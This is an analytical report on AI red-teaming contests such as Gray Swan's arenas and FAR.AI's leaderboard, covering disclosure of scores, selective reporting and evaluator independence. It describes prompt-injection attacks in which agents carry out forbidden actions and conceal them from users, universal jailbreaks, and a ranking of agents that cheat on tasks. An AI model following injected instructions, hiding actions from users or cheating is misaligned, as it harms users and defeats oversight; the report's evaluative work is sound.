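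Participants are also credited unevenly. Gray Swan listed its ten most successful participants of 2025 by username, with their winnings. The later arena's most striking discovery was the template that worked on nine models, and all 63 versions came from one person. Dziemian's announcement presents it under the heading "We found a universal attack" and doesn't name the participant. There may be a good reason, such as privacy or not wanting to draw attention to someone who can break so many models. But researchers who report ordinary software flaws can usually expect public acknowledgement, and an arena could let participants choose whether to be named.

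## What developers can keep out of public view

A developer can keep private that its model was a target in a red-teaming contest, how often attacks on the model succeeded, the attacks themselves, and what the developer changed in response. Gray Swan's contracts with developers aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which of these a developer may insist on withholding and which Gray Swan decides alone.

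| Kept back | On the public record | Likely | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model was tested | Gray Swan's results for 2025 leave seven of 22 models unnamed | Some of the seven belong to Google DeepMind and Amazon | How many models developers test in private arenas |
| The score | A ranking from November 2026 shows 24 of 26 models | Developers receive scores for versions they never release | Whether a developer can have a score removed |
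| The attacks | Gray Swan published 95 from the later arena and a few shortened examples from 2025 | Most will stay private while Gray Swan uses them for testing | Whether a developer can veto the release of an attack |
| The fix | Developers receive attacks so that they can train defences | Some have trained on them | What any developer changed after either contest |

### The unnamed models of 2025

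Gray Swan published scores for the seven unnamed models of 2025, so their developers withheld only which product each score belonged to. Researchers can still use the scores to study how widely models differ, but they are no help to someone choosing a model.

The benchmark that Gray Swan built from the contest helps estimate how many models are missing. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the researchers ran it on 19 models, including "all publicly available challenge models" and some others. At least two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the contest, so the benchmark covered at most 17 of the contest's 22 entries. That leaves at least five missing, or at least three if the researchers counted the two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one model and did the same for o3-mini.

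If the researchers' description is accurate, the missing models were not publicly available when they ran the benchmark, up to sixteen weeks after the contest. A developer may have dropped such a model, launched a retrained version under another name, or not launched it yet. In the first two cases, the attacked version will probably never be released, and its score can't be matched to any model on sale.

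Some of the seven anonymous models were probably already public. In an analysis of successful attacks from the contest, the paper reports how often one reusable attack worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It doesn't list these three among the newcomers, so they were most likely contest models, although Gray Swan's results in May named no Google models. Google had released all three before the contest opened, so the anonymity can't have been meant to keep a launch secret. Avoiding bad publicity is a more plausible reason, since the same attack worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of the scenarios.

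The Hazard Hunt, a much newer contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, has a similar gap. Gray Swan left two of the 26 tested models off the published chart. The two may be unreleased, or they may have had technical problems or too few attempts for a fair score. A one-line note on the chart would explain the omission.

Organisers also leave out results for their own reasons. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the later arena's first wave, which had four scenarios, from their final reporting. They don't explain why, but the wave was probably a trial run. They excluded it for every model, so the decision is unlikely to have favoured one developer.

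The public knows that these contests took place, but Gray Swan's private arenas can stay entirely out of public view. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as free to engage outside assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to give useful results. That is reasonable advice for planning tests, but it also leaves developers to decide whether a test happens at all.

Sometimes the public learns that a test took place but never sees the score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite after which the partners published only their method. They may have wanted mainly to show that the method worked, but readers can't tell whether they withheld the score for that reason or because it was bad.

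### What developers changed afterwards

Fixes are the hardest of the four for outsiders to see. The saved attacks from the later arena worked much less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have trained the newer model on the 2025 attack data that Gray Swan promised its co-sponsors. It could equally have trained it on its own attacks, or the improvement could be a side effect of other training. The public figures are consistent with all three explanations.

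When developers don't disclose their repairs, it is difficult to tell whether arenas improve security. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses publicly available evidence to analyse how companies respond to outside evaluations. A study based on such evidence cannot distinguish a developer that repairs a weakness quietly from one that does nothing.

Developers have a fair reason to keep some details of a fix private, because an attacker who knows exactly what a filter looks for can write attacks that avoid it. But a developer could publish the date of a change and the share of old attacks that still work without revealing much. Customers would then know whether to move to the new version. Companies still running the old version especially need this information, and they may have no other way to get it.

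### What goes into a system card

The developer writes the system card, so it decides whether an arena result appears there. Gray Swan offers developers severity classifications and reproductions of attacks, which they can cite in system cards, safety reports and regulatory submissions. There is no public count of the findings that developers received but didn't cite.

A developer that cites a result also chooses how to express it. For the 2025 contest, it could accurately report that 1.47% of chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, ended in a break, or that participants broke the model in all 44 scenarios. On the benchmark built from the contest, a single attack per scenario broke models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly all of them.

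Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gives a more recent example. It had the highest break rate in the November Hazard Hunt, 11.4% per attempt. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 94.3% for the same model on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, apparently the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The two tests use different scenarios, but the figures are closer than they look. If each attempt has an 11.4% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

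1 − (1 − 0.114)¹⁵ ≈ 84%.

Developers varied widely in what they chose to disclose in their 2025 documents. In the November system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported results from a benchmark that Gray Swan had developed and run. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Readers could not have worked out the last figure from the first alone. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate within a hundred attempts would be about 99%. The reported rate was much lower, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

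OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported a 56.8% attack success rate against GPT-5 within ten attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, the lowest among the models shown. The Anthropic model in that comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic had released Claude 4 in May. OpenAI may have used the results that Gray Swan had ready. Anthropic's comparison in November included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both less than two weeks old.

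For its Gemini 2.5 report, Google used its own automated attacks and compared Gemini models only with one another. The results show whether Google is improving but not how it ranks against other developers. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentioned recurring red-teaming exercises but gave no attack success rates.

Developers also choose whether to report results for the bare model or for the model with its filters on. Either is defensible if they state which one in the card.

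The developer also chooses which tests to cite. Faisal reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in Gray Swan's December 2026 ranking of how rarely agents cheat on tasks. On indirect prompt injection, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Each company could truthfully advertise a good result from the same organiser in the same week. Even a developer whose model is no better than its rival's can usually find something to cite. If each of six tests is a coin toss between them, the chance that it wins at least one is

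1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Assessments can do that only if results that go against a claim are also made public.

### Why the best of several results is too good

Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers scores for different checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and different safeguard settings. These scores help a developer find the version that resists attacks best. It is a problem if the developer then publishes the best score as though it had run only one test.

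Suppose that a developer tests five versions of a model, that attacks really succeed against each of them 2% of the time, and that each version faces 1,000 attempts. Luck will move the measured rates up and down. The typical error in one measurement, called the standard error, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points.

The lowest of five such results falls on average about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate, so the developer can expect to publish roughly

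2% − 1.16 × 0.44% ≈ 1.5%.

The published version would look a quarter more robust than it is. With ten versions, the expected figure falls to about 1.3%. No one has to cheat for this to happen, and the developer may believe it picked the best version.

More attempts reduce the error. With 12,000 attempts per version, about as many as Claude Opus 4.5 received in the later arena, the best of five would come out near 1.85%. But that calculation treats attempts as independent, and in an arena a few skilled people produce a large share of the breaks. If one of them happens to concentrate on a particular version, its result could shift more than the formula suggests.

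If the versions really differ, choosing the best one is sensible and benefits customers. But the score used to choose it will still tend to be too good. The remedy is to test the chosen version again with fresh attempts and publish that second result, along with the number of versions tested.

The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by which of two anonymous answers users prefer, not by resistance to attack. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there in the months before it released Llama 4. Developers could choose which variant's score became public. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model and got two different scores, which shows that a developer can raise its published score by picking the better result, even when the variants are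 equally good.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that their policy on pre-release testing was public and open to every developer, and that a company doesn't treat others unfairly by submitting more models. They also disputed the size of the effect, pointing out that a released model keeps collecting new votes.

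If private testing gave a model a starting score that was too high by chance, later votes will pull it back towards the true value. Later votes help less when the advertised score belongs to a different model. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the high score of an experimental chat version that it hadn't released, and the version people could download ranked far lower.

An attack contest has a closing date, so later attempts can't correct a lucky result unless the organiser tests the same version again. But a developer would struggle to enter 27 variants in a public contest with only 13 or 22 models. Anthropic's three entries in the later arena were separate products, all named in the results. Private arenas and automated attacks don't have this limit on entries, so selective reporting is more likely there. There is no public evidence that a developer has reported Gray Swan's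 results selectively.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a website that deals with part of this problem. The company promises to run each new model release on its benchmarks and "publish every result". At launch the site had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, with data that anyone can reuse. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, and still sells private evaluations to developers.

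If Gray Swan keeps the promise, a developer can no longer hide a poor score on these benchmarks by leaving it out of the system card. This would be a real change because, as Faisal notes, most safety data now comes from developers themselves. The tracker also has a public changelog, which makes it easier to notice when Gray Swan adds or changes a result.

However, the promise covers only releases, not checkpoints that a developer tested privately and never launched, or earlier versions of a model that the developer retrained before launch. The tracker can therefore show how the final product performed but not how many versions came before it.

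Coverage of released models is also uneven. The reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same date, but Astra's contains 16 results and Sol's contains nine. The report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon contains eight. The cheating benchmark covers 20 models, while the chemical and biological misuse benchmarks each cover 54. Even if Gray Swan publishes every result, it still decides which comparisons exist by choosing which tests to run. The most likely reason for the gaps is cost, particularly with older models.

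The 78 reports cover releases measured on benchmarks, while the count of 147 models tested in the Arena covers contests since 2024. The larger count may include pre-release versions, and a model tested only in a contest might not get a report, so the difference doesn't mean that Gray Swan is hiding 69 results. A list of all 147 that marked the unnamed entries would show how many results remain without a public name.

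Gray Swan's only promise for its contests is to evaluate models anonymously. The tracker's front page links to an independence policy, but the page itself doesn't cover whether developers may comment on a result before it is published, or what happens when a pre-release model later goes on sale. Letting developers correct factual errors would be harmless, and many evaluators do so, but developers would benefit much more from a right to delay publication until after launch.

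Gray Swan also lists its own product in the tables. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a "Gray Swan Cygnet" version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It has used the name Cygnet for models it has hardened against attack. The ordinary Nemotron did very badly on the same kind of test. Publishing both results is informative, but it also makes the tracker an advertisement for Gray Swan's work.

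### What the law requires

No law in California, New York or the European Union specifically requires a developer to publish its score from a red-teaming arena. The closest rules cover catastrophic or systemic risk, and most contest scenarios are far less serious.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which it used third-party evaluators. The statute defines catastrophic risk by events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An assistant hiding an urgent email falls far below that threshold, but the publication duty might cover a contest about cyberattacks or biological weapons if the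 developer used it in its assessment.

Even then, the company could summarise the findings, and it may remove material to protect trade secrets or security. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, a regulator could use that ban against a developer that published the best of twenty results as if it were the only one, but the regulator would first have to learn about the other nineteen.

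Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Such records would help an investigator, but the public would not automatically see them.

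The European Union asks developers for more information, but most of it goes to regulators rather than the public. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and document it, and regulators can request the documents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and include any available reports by outside evaluators. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out commercially sensitive information.

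The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's terms for outside evaluators. Signatories should give them enough time and information, past test results, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict confidentiality rules. People who attack an anonymous model through a text box clearly don't get this access or information, though Gray Swan could qualify as the evaluator and use the crowd as one of its methods. The confidentiality rules show that the code is mainly meant to inform the developer and the regulator.

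These duties all apply to models that reach the market, so a developer that abandons a version after a bad arena result usually does not have to report the result.

Companies' voluntary policies have a similar focus. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies. These typically commit the company to evaluating whether its models are approaching dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. An agent can be easy to hijack without having any of these capabilities. Outsiders can also ask companies about their testing. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has six questions on external safety testing before deployment, but companies can decline to answer.

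### Publishing scores while holding back attacks

There is a good case for keeping attacks secret, because people can copy them and developers can train on them, but a much weaker case for withholding scores. A score such as 8.5% might suggest to an attacker which company's agents to try first, but the attacker could learn that in an afternoon. Customers comparing suppliers have few other sources. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

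FAR.AI showed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an evaluator can name the weak models in public, including those of large companies.

Publishing results quickly isn't very difficult either. Gray Swan posted a ranking from the Hazard Hunt within about a week of the contest's end, much sooner than for either of the two main cases.

Unfinished models are a harder case, because a headline about an early version could mislead people about the final product. If Gray Swan published every early version's score with a name attached, developers might move early testing from public contests to private arenas. The public would then learn less, and fewer people would look for weaknesses before launch.

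Gray Swan doesn't need to offer developers anonymity in return for access to models already on sale, because it can test those without their help. It could name them all as soon as the verdicts are final. Developers might threaten to withdraw sponsorship, which would be a reason to find other funding but wouldn't be a security reason to keep the names secret.

For pre-release models, Gray Swan could publish an anonymous score immediately, as it did in 2025, and add the name and version date when the developer launches the model or after a fixed period such as six months. The developer would have time to fix the model and could publish a new test result beside the old score. If it never launched the model, the entry could name the company and state that the version was abandoned.

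Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, so that others can see when a trial's results are missing. This partly addresses the problem of unreported tests. An arena could do the same by publishing, before each contest, how many versions each developer has entered. This would reveal a little about companies' plans, but it would let readers see, at least for public contests, whether a score was a developer's only one or the best of ten.

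The contract would need a rule covering private tests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators working inside AI companies to be transparent about their methods and findings, their access and the terms of the evaluation. The letter doesn't address arenas, but Gray Swan could meet the condition on terms without revealing any attacks, by publishing the standard clauses on naming, review and delay that developers accept when they enter a model.

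## Whether an arena counts as independent testing

Outside AI, auditors usually sort tests by who carries them out. In first-party testing, a company tests its own product. In second-party testing, a customer inspects a supplier's goods, which counts as second-party because the customer has a stake in the deal. In third-party testing, an outsider with no stake in the result does the testing.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was mostly first-party testing, since Microsoft ran the contest against its own defences. Gray Swan's contests are harder to classify. Gray Swan made none of the models in the two main cases, but the developers sponsor its contests and buy its products, and one developer proposed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Calling these contests "third-party" is accurate in a narrow sense, but it leaves their independence largely unresolved.

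### Six questions about a test

To judge an arena's independence, it is more useful to ask separately who chooses the targets, who writes the test, who pays, who judges, who holds the data, and who may publish without the tested company's consent.

A developer that chooses the targets can enter its best model against a rival's old one. If it writes the test, it can pick tasks it has already trained its model on. If it pays for the test, it can threaten not to fund the next one. A judge friendly to the developer can reject borderline breaks, and whoever holds the data decides whether anyone else can check the verdicts.

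The right to publish probably matters most. If a developer can veto publication, the public will see only the results the developer likes, even if they are all accurate. Payment matters less than people tend to assume, if the parties agree on the fee in advance and the tester has many other customers.

Independence can also limit a tester's access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outsiders without conflicts of interest often can't see enough to assess a risk, while the company can see a great deal but has less credibility. Gray Swan needs some of its ties to get access to unreleased models, because a developer won't give one to an organiser it distrusts, but this doesn't justify those ties for testing models already on sale.

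### What the new standards ask of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on evaluators inside AI companies, has a standard called AEF-1. Transluce's invitation to the group's San Diego launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the group as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest and announces plans for a new standard for their evaluations. Brundage and colleagues call AEF-1 the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI (the most capable systems).

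SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, helped to write AEF-1. AEF-1 groups its requirements under five headings: sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, open methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Evaluators must disclose conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer, and their pay must not depend on what they find.

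SecureBio's practice shows how an evaluator can meet these demands. It asks for a version of the model close to the one going on sale and another without safety filters, and it reports which versions it received. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Where appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's, so readers don't have to rely on the company's summary.

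SecureBio also forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. Gray Swan lets developers train on the attacks it gives them, which makes its contests more useful for fixing models and less useful for testing them.

Brundage and colleagues set stricter conditions for auditors. The person leading an audit should own no direct stake in the company, and staff who move between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period. An audit firm should keep its audits strictly separate from its other services, and no single client should supply a large share of its revenue. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, though Brundage and colleagues suspect the cap may have to be higher in a field with so few large developers.

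Gray Swan would fail the condition on separating services, because it sells security products to companies whose models it ranks. Its chief scientist's role in overseeing OpenAI would also be a problem. The revenue limit can't be checked. With 20 customers paying equal amounts, each would supply 5% of revenue, but a large AI developer probably pays far more than the average.

These conditions are for auditors, and Gray Swan runs contests. A contest that fails them can still produce correct results, but readers have to examine the evidence for each result rather than rely on the organiser's position alone.

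The tested companies are also writing guidance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers lessons from the developer's side and is meant to inform the emerging standards.

Governments have moved more slowly. In June 2026 the EU AI Office was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), how independent an outside evaluator should have to be under the EU's code of practice. A month later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, and its guidance treats third-party evaluators as crucial to trust in AI.

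### The argument that an arena is independent

Four points in defense of Gray Swan's contests are each at least partly true: anyone can enter, the targets are anonymous, the judges are outsiders, and Gray Swan publishes results that embarrass its sponsors.

Open entry prevents a developer from choosing lenient attackers. A company hiring a red team may pick one it gets on with, and the team may want to be hired again. Contest participants have no such relationship to protect, and most of the prize money goes to people who break models.

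Participants can attack only what the scenarios allow. In the later arena, an attacker controlled one piece of text in one place, and the agent then had a single turn, so the 464 participants could not have found a weakness that took, for example, five emails over a week to exploit. The crowd was also narrower than its size suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks, and in four of them one person wrote every attack. Open entry does mean that no developer chose the participants, but the organiser and its advisers still decide what can be attacked.

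Anonymous targets stop participants from going easy on a favourite company. Gray Swan still knows which model is which, as any organiser must, and decides when each one joins, whether it reasons before answering and which filters to turn off. It helps that the language model used as a judge apparently didn't know which model it was judging. Its instructions included the scenario, the criteria and the conversation without the attacker's text, but no model name. It may still favour replies written in its own style, so running a second judge from a different developer would be a sensible check.

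The claim about outside judges fits the 2025 contest, where UK AISI heard the appeals, much better than the later arena. A defender of the later arena could answer that a program did all or part of the judging in 39 of the 41 scenarios, without favouritism. Gray Swan has also published the judging system, so anyone can inspect its criteria, which makes them easier to check than UK AISI's unpublished rulings. But people chose those criteria, and different ones could have produced quite different results.

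Gray Swan publishes results that are unfavorable to its sponsors. Attackers broke every model in both contests. Although 11 Meta employees were among the later paper's authors, the paper reports that open-weight models, including Meta's, were generally among the more vulnerable. But outsiders can't count any results that Gray Swan didn't publish, and in 2025 developers kept the names of seven models out of the ranking. The later arena named all 13 models, which answers much of this concern for that contest, although outsiders don't know whether a developer could have refused.

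### Anthropic's part in the later arena

Anthropic proposed the later arena and advised on its design, and none of these protections applies at that stage. It also made suggestions on the paper's writing, and three of the 31 authors worked for it. In total, 17 of the 31 worked for Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which all had models in the ranking.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Anthropic's other two models had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. No Google employee was an author.

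If a drug company proposed a trial, advised on its design and helped write it up, and its drug came first, readers would be right to look for other evidence. Quite a lot of such evidence is available in this case.

The shuffled names make it unlikely that participants favoured Claude or singled out Gemini, but they don't prevent bias in the design, since a scenario that suits Claude would still suit it under a different name.

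The rerun after the contest addresses a different concern, that participants put more skill or effort into attacking some models than others. In the rerun, the saved attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an 18-fold difference, compared with 17-fold in the contest.

Most of the saved attacks came from breaks of weaker models, so the full set overstates Claude's robustness. Grouping the attacks by the model they originally broke avoids this problem. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model, but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5. The mix of attacks can't explain that difference, but a bias in the scenarios or the scoring still could, because the rerun kept both the same.

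Claude's standing in the 2025 contest is the best answer to the worry about design. The contest had different scenarios and included direct attacks, and Anthropic joined as a sponsor only after it began. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* still found Claude models the most robust.

But the 2025 result also suggests that Anthropic may have had a self-serving motive for proposing the later contest. It already had good reason to expect to do well, and a company that is ahead in one kind of security gains from a public contest in that kind, even if the contest is fair and the ranking accurate. Anthropic may equally have proposed the contest because it worries about prompt injection, which would also explain why it had trained its models against it.

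### How the scoring rule affected Claude's lead

Most scenarios also tested the agent's final reply, above all for concealment, and this second test had a large effect on the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the test of the reply:

16% × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%.

For Claude Opus 4.5 only 23.7% of such cases passed. Working backwards from its final rate, it must have carried out the forbidden action in roughly

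0.5% ÷ 0.237 ≈ 2.1%

of attempts. Counting harmful actions alone, Gemini's rate is about eight times Claude's instead of 17 times. Both figures are approximate, because nine scenarios used only one judge, and participants probably didn't submit every attempt in which the agent acted but then told the user.

The order at the top might also change under the simpler rule. Dziemian and colleagues say that the more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out harmful actions 1% to 3% of the time, so GPT-5 could have come first.

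There are decent reasons to require concealment, since a user who learns that the assistant has followed a stranger's instructions can change a password or warn a colleague. But an agent that sends money to a thief and then reports it has still sent the money. No public evidence shows that Anthropic suggested the rule, and Dziemian and colleagues present it as one of their study's main contributions. Even so, a reasonable design decision like this one can double one company's lead when every verdict is correct.

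The mix of scenarios seems to have mattered less. Gemini's rate was about 15 times Claude's both in the scenarios with ordinary tools and in those with a graphical screen, so changing the balance between the two would hardly affect the comparison. The coding scenarios are harder to assess. They used transcripts from real coding tools, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the transcripts resemble the models' safety training material. A developer whose tool had produced the transcripts might have had an advantage, but the researchers don't identify the tools.

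There is strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted these attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fairly good evidence that it was the most robust of the 13 models. The 17-fold gap depends heavily on the scoring. Readers can accept the main comparison because of this evidence, even though the contest was not independent of Anthropic.

Gray Swan could test for design bias with little extra effort by having UK AISI or CAISI write a quarter of the scenarios and keep them from every developer until the contest opened. If the ranking on those scenarios matched the ranking on the rest, it would matter much less who had advised on the design.

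### Why the rates don't measure deployed security

Dziemian and colleagues warn that the attack success rates "should not be interpreted as measures of model security in real deployment scenarios". Participants spread their effort unevenly, knew more than a real attacker would, and faced models without filters.

They also warn against taking comfort from a low rate, because an agent may read thousands of outside inputs a day. Suppose that an agent reads 5,000 a day, that one in 1,000 contains an attack, and that 0.5% of attacks succeed. The expected number of successes is

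5,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.025 a day,

or one every 40 days. A company with 100 such agents would suffer two or three a day.

Calling the results an upper bound needs some care, because 0.5% is an average over all attempts, including those by beginners and those people made while still working out an idea. Someone with a working attack does much better, because at least half of the saved attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when Gray Swan reran them on the same model. If such an attack spread online, a company using Opus 4.5 might face a success rate nearer 50% until someone fixed the weakness. The upper bound also applies only to single-turn attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues note that multi-step attacks have had some success.

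### The same questions for five tests

| Question | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | LLMail-Inject | AI Security Leaderboard | CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Gray Swan; developers supplied some unreleased models | Gray Swan, in a contest Anthropic proposed | Microsoft | FAR.AI | CAISI |
| Who wrote the test? | Gray Swan and UK AISI staff, in unclear shares | Gray Swan, with help from Meta and advice from others | Microsoft and academic partners | FAR.AI; outside experts reviewed half the requests | CAISI |
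| Who paid? | UK AISI and developers | UK AISI and developers | Microsoft | No funder named | US government |
| Who judged? | AI judges; UK AISI on appeal | A program and a language model | Automatic checks; Microsoft had the final say | Language models, spot-checked by FAR.AI staff | CAISI |
| Who holds the data? | Gray Swan; it promised co-sponsors all attacks | Gray Swan and both institutes; developers have part | The public | FAR.AI; full report on request for approved readers | CAISI |
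| Could the organiser publish without the developers' consent? | Scores yes, some names apparently no | Unclear | Microsoft was testing itself | Yes | Yes |

Of the four non-government tests, FAR.AI's has the strongest claim to independence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking independent, and the technical report behind it, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), largely supports that. The report describes tests of seven models from four developers in June and July 2026. The testers reached the models through the interfaces ordinary customers use, with the developers' safeguards in place, so no developer had to agree to the test.

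The testers looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a harmful request that it should refuse, and they called one universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations put together by an experienced red-teamer. The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the red-teamer's combinations produced 385 and 231. Neither approach found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

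The developers saw the full report before publication so they could correct factual errors and start repairs. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same procedure for audits, as long as the company can't influence the conclusions.

The judging is still a weak point in FAR.AI's test. Its automatic judges ran on GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, and one of the two models that withstood the attacks was also OpenAI's. FAR.AI staff checked 600 verdicts by hand and agreed with 89% of them. The judges rarely reported false successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real ones. Only 100 of the checked responses came from GPT-5.5, and attacks on that model rarely worked, so the sample can't show whether the judges were more likely to miss a success against an OpenAI model.

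The missed successes also interact with the 75% threshold. If the judges missed 23.6% of successes on every type of request, an attack that worked every single time would score about

100% − 23.6% = 76.4%,

barely enough to count as universal. Some effective attacks have probably fallen below the line, for strong and weak models alike. The large gap between the models is very unlikely to be an error, but finding none at all is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

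FAR.AI also has ties to the industry. It has helped developers improve their safeguards by testing models before and after release, and it works with UK AISI.

FAR.AI's leaderboard slightly supports the later arena's ranking, since Anthropic and OpenAI again did well and Google badly in a test that Anthropic didn't propose. The support is only slight because the leaderboard covered newer models with their filters on and didn't involve agents. xAI's results show how much the two tests differ. In the arena's rerun, Grok 4 was in the same top tier as the Claude and GPT models, but Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than any other model on the leaderboard.

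CAISI needed even less help from the developer to evaluate DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them. It found them more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American models. They were sometimes easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware or passing on a user's login details.

DeepSeek could hardly have influenced this evaluation, but CAISI had its own interest. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the White House had told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to study Chinese frontier models. A government that wants its own country's companies to win isn't neutral, even though it has no financial tie to them.

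The later arena offers a partial check on CAISI's finding. Attacks on DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in every scenario it faced, which is consistent with that finding. But attacks also succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model with the highest attack success rate of the 13 models. Any comparison of DeepSeek with "leading" American models therefore depends a good deal on which American models the tester picks.

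### Arena results in system cards and regulatory submissions

Gray Swan offers developers findings they can cite in these documents. The offer is attractive because outside results carry more weight than a company's own, but how much more depends on details that a short citation usually leaves out.

A careful writer would say that human attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts across 37 scenarios, with filters off and concealment usually required, in a contest that Anthropic had proposed. Shortening this to "Independent testing found a 0.5% attack success rate" would mislead most readers. Developers should also state in the system card who paid, which version people attacked, and whether the developer could have stopped publication. It would help if testers published their own report next to the company's, as SecureBio does, so that readers could compare the two.

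Safety reports usually argue that a risk is acceptable, but a contest is much better at disproving claims than proving them. One accepted break is enough to refute the claim that an agent never forwards private emails. Proving a claim is harder because participants might have found more breaks with another week or a larger prize.

A regulator can ask for material the public can't see, including the contract, the full set of attacks and any earlier results. If it does, an arena finding should be more useful in a regulatory submission than in a system card. The regulator also has to decide whether the organiser qualifies as an independent evaluator. The EU AI Office was consulting on the European rules for this, so a developer that cites Gray Swan as an independent evaluator in Europe takes a small risk that it won't qualify under them.

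### Testing a model and auditing a company

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

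An arena tests a model, so it is not an audit of the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as checking a developer's safety claims and practices using deep access to non-public information. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about a whole system from examining one part of it.

A company whose model does very well in an arena might still be running a stronger model internally without filters. Its managers might have overruled the safety team to meet a launch date, or an intruder might be able to copy the model from its servers. Arena participants can't discover any of this by sending prompts to the model, but an auditor can, by interviewing staff, reading records of decisions and checking whether the company followed its own release procedure.

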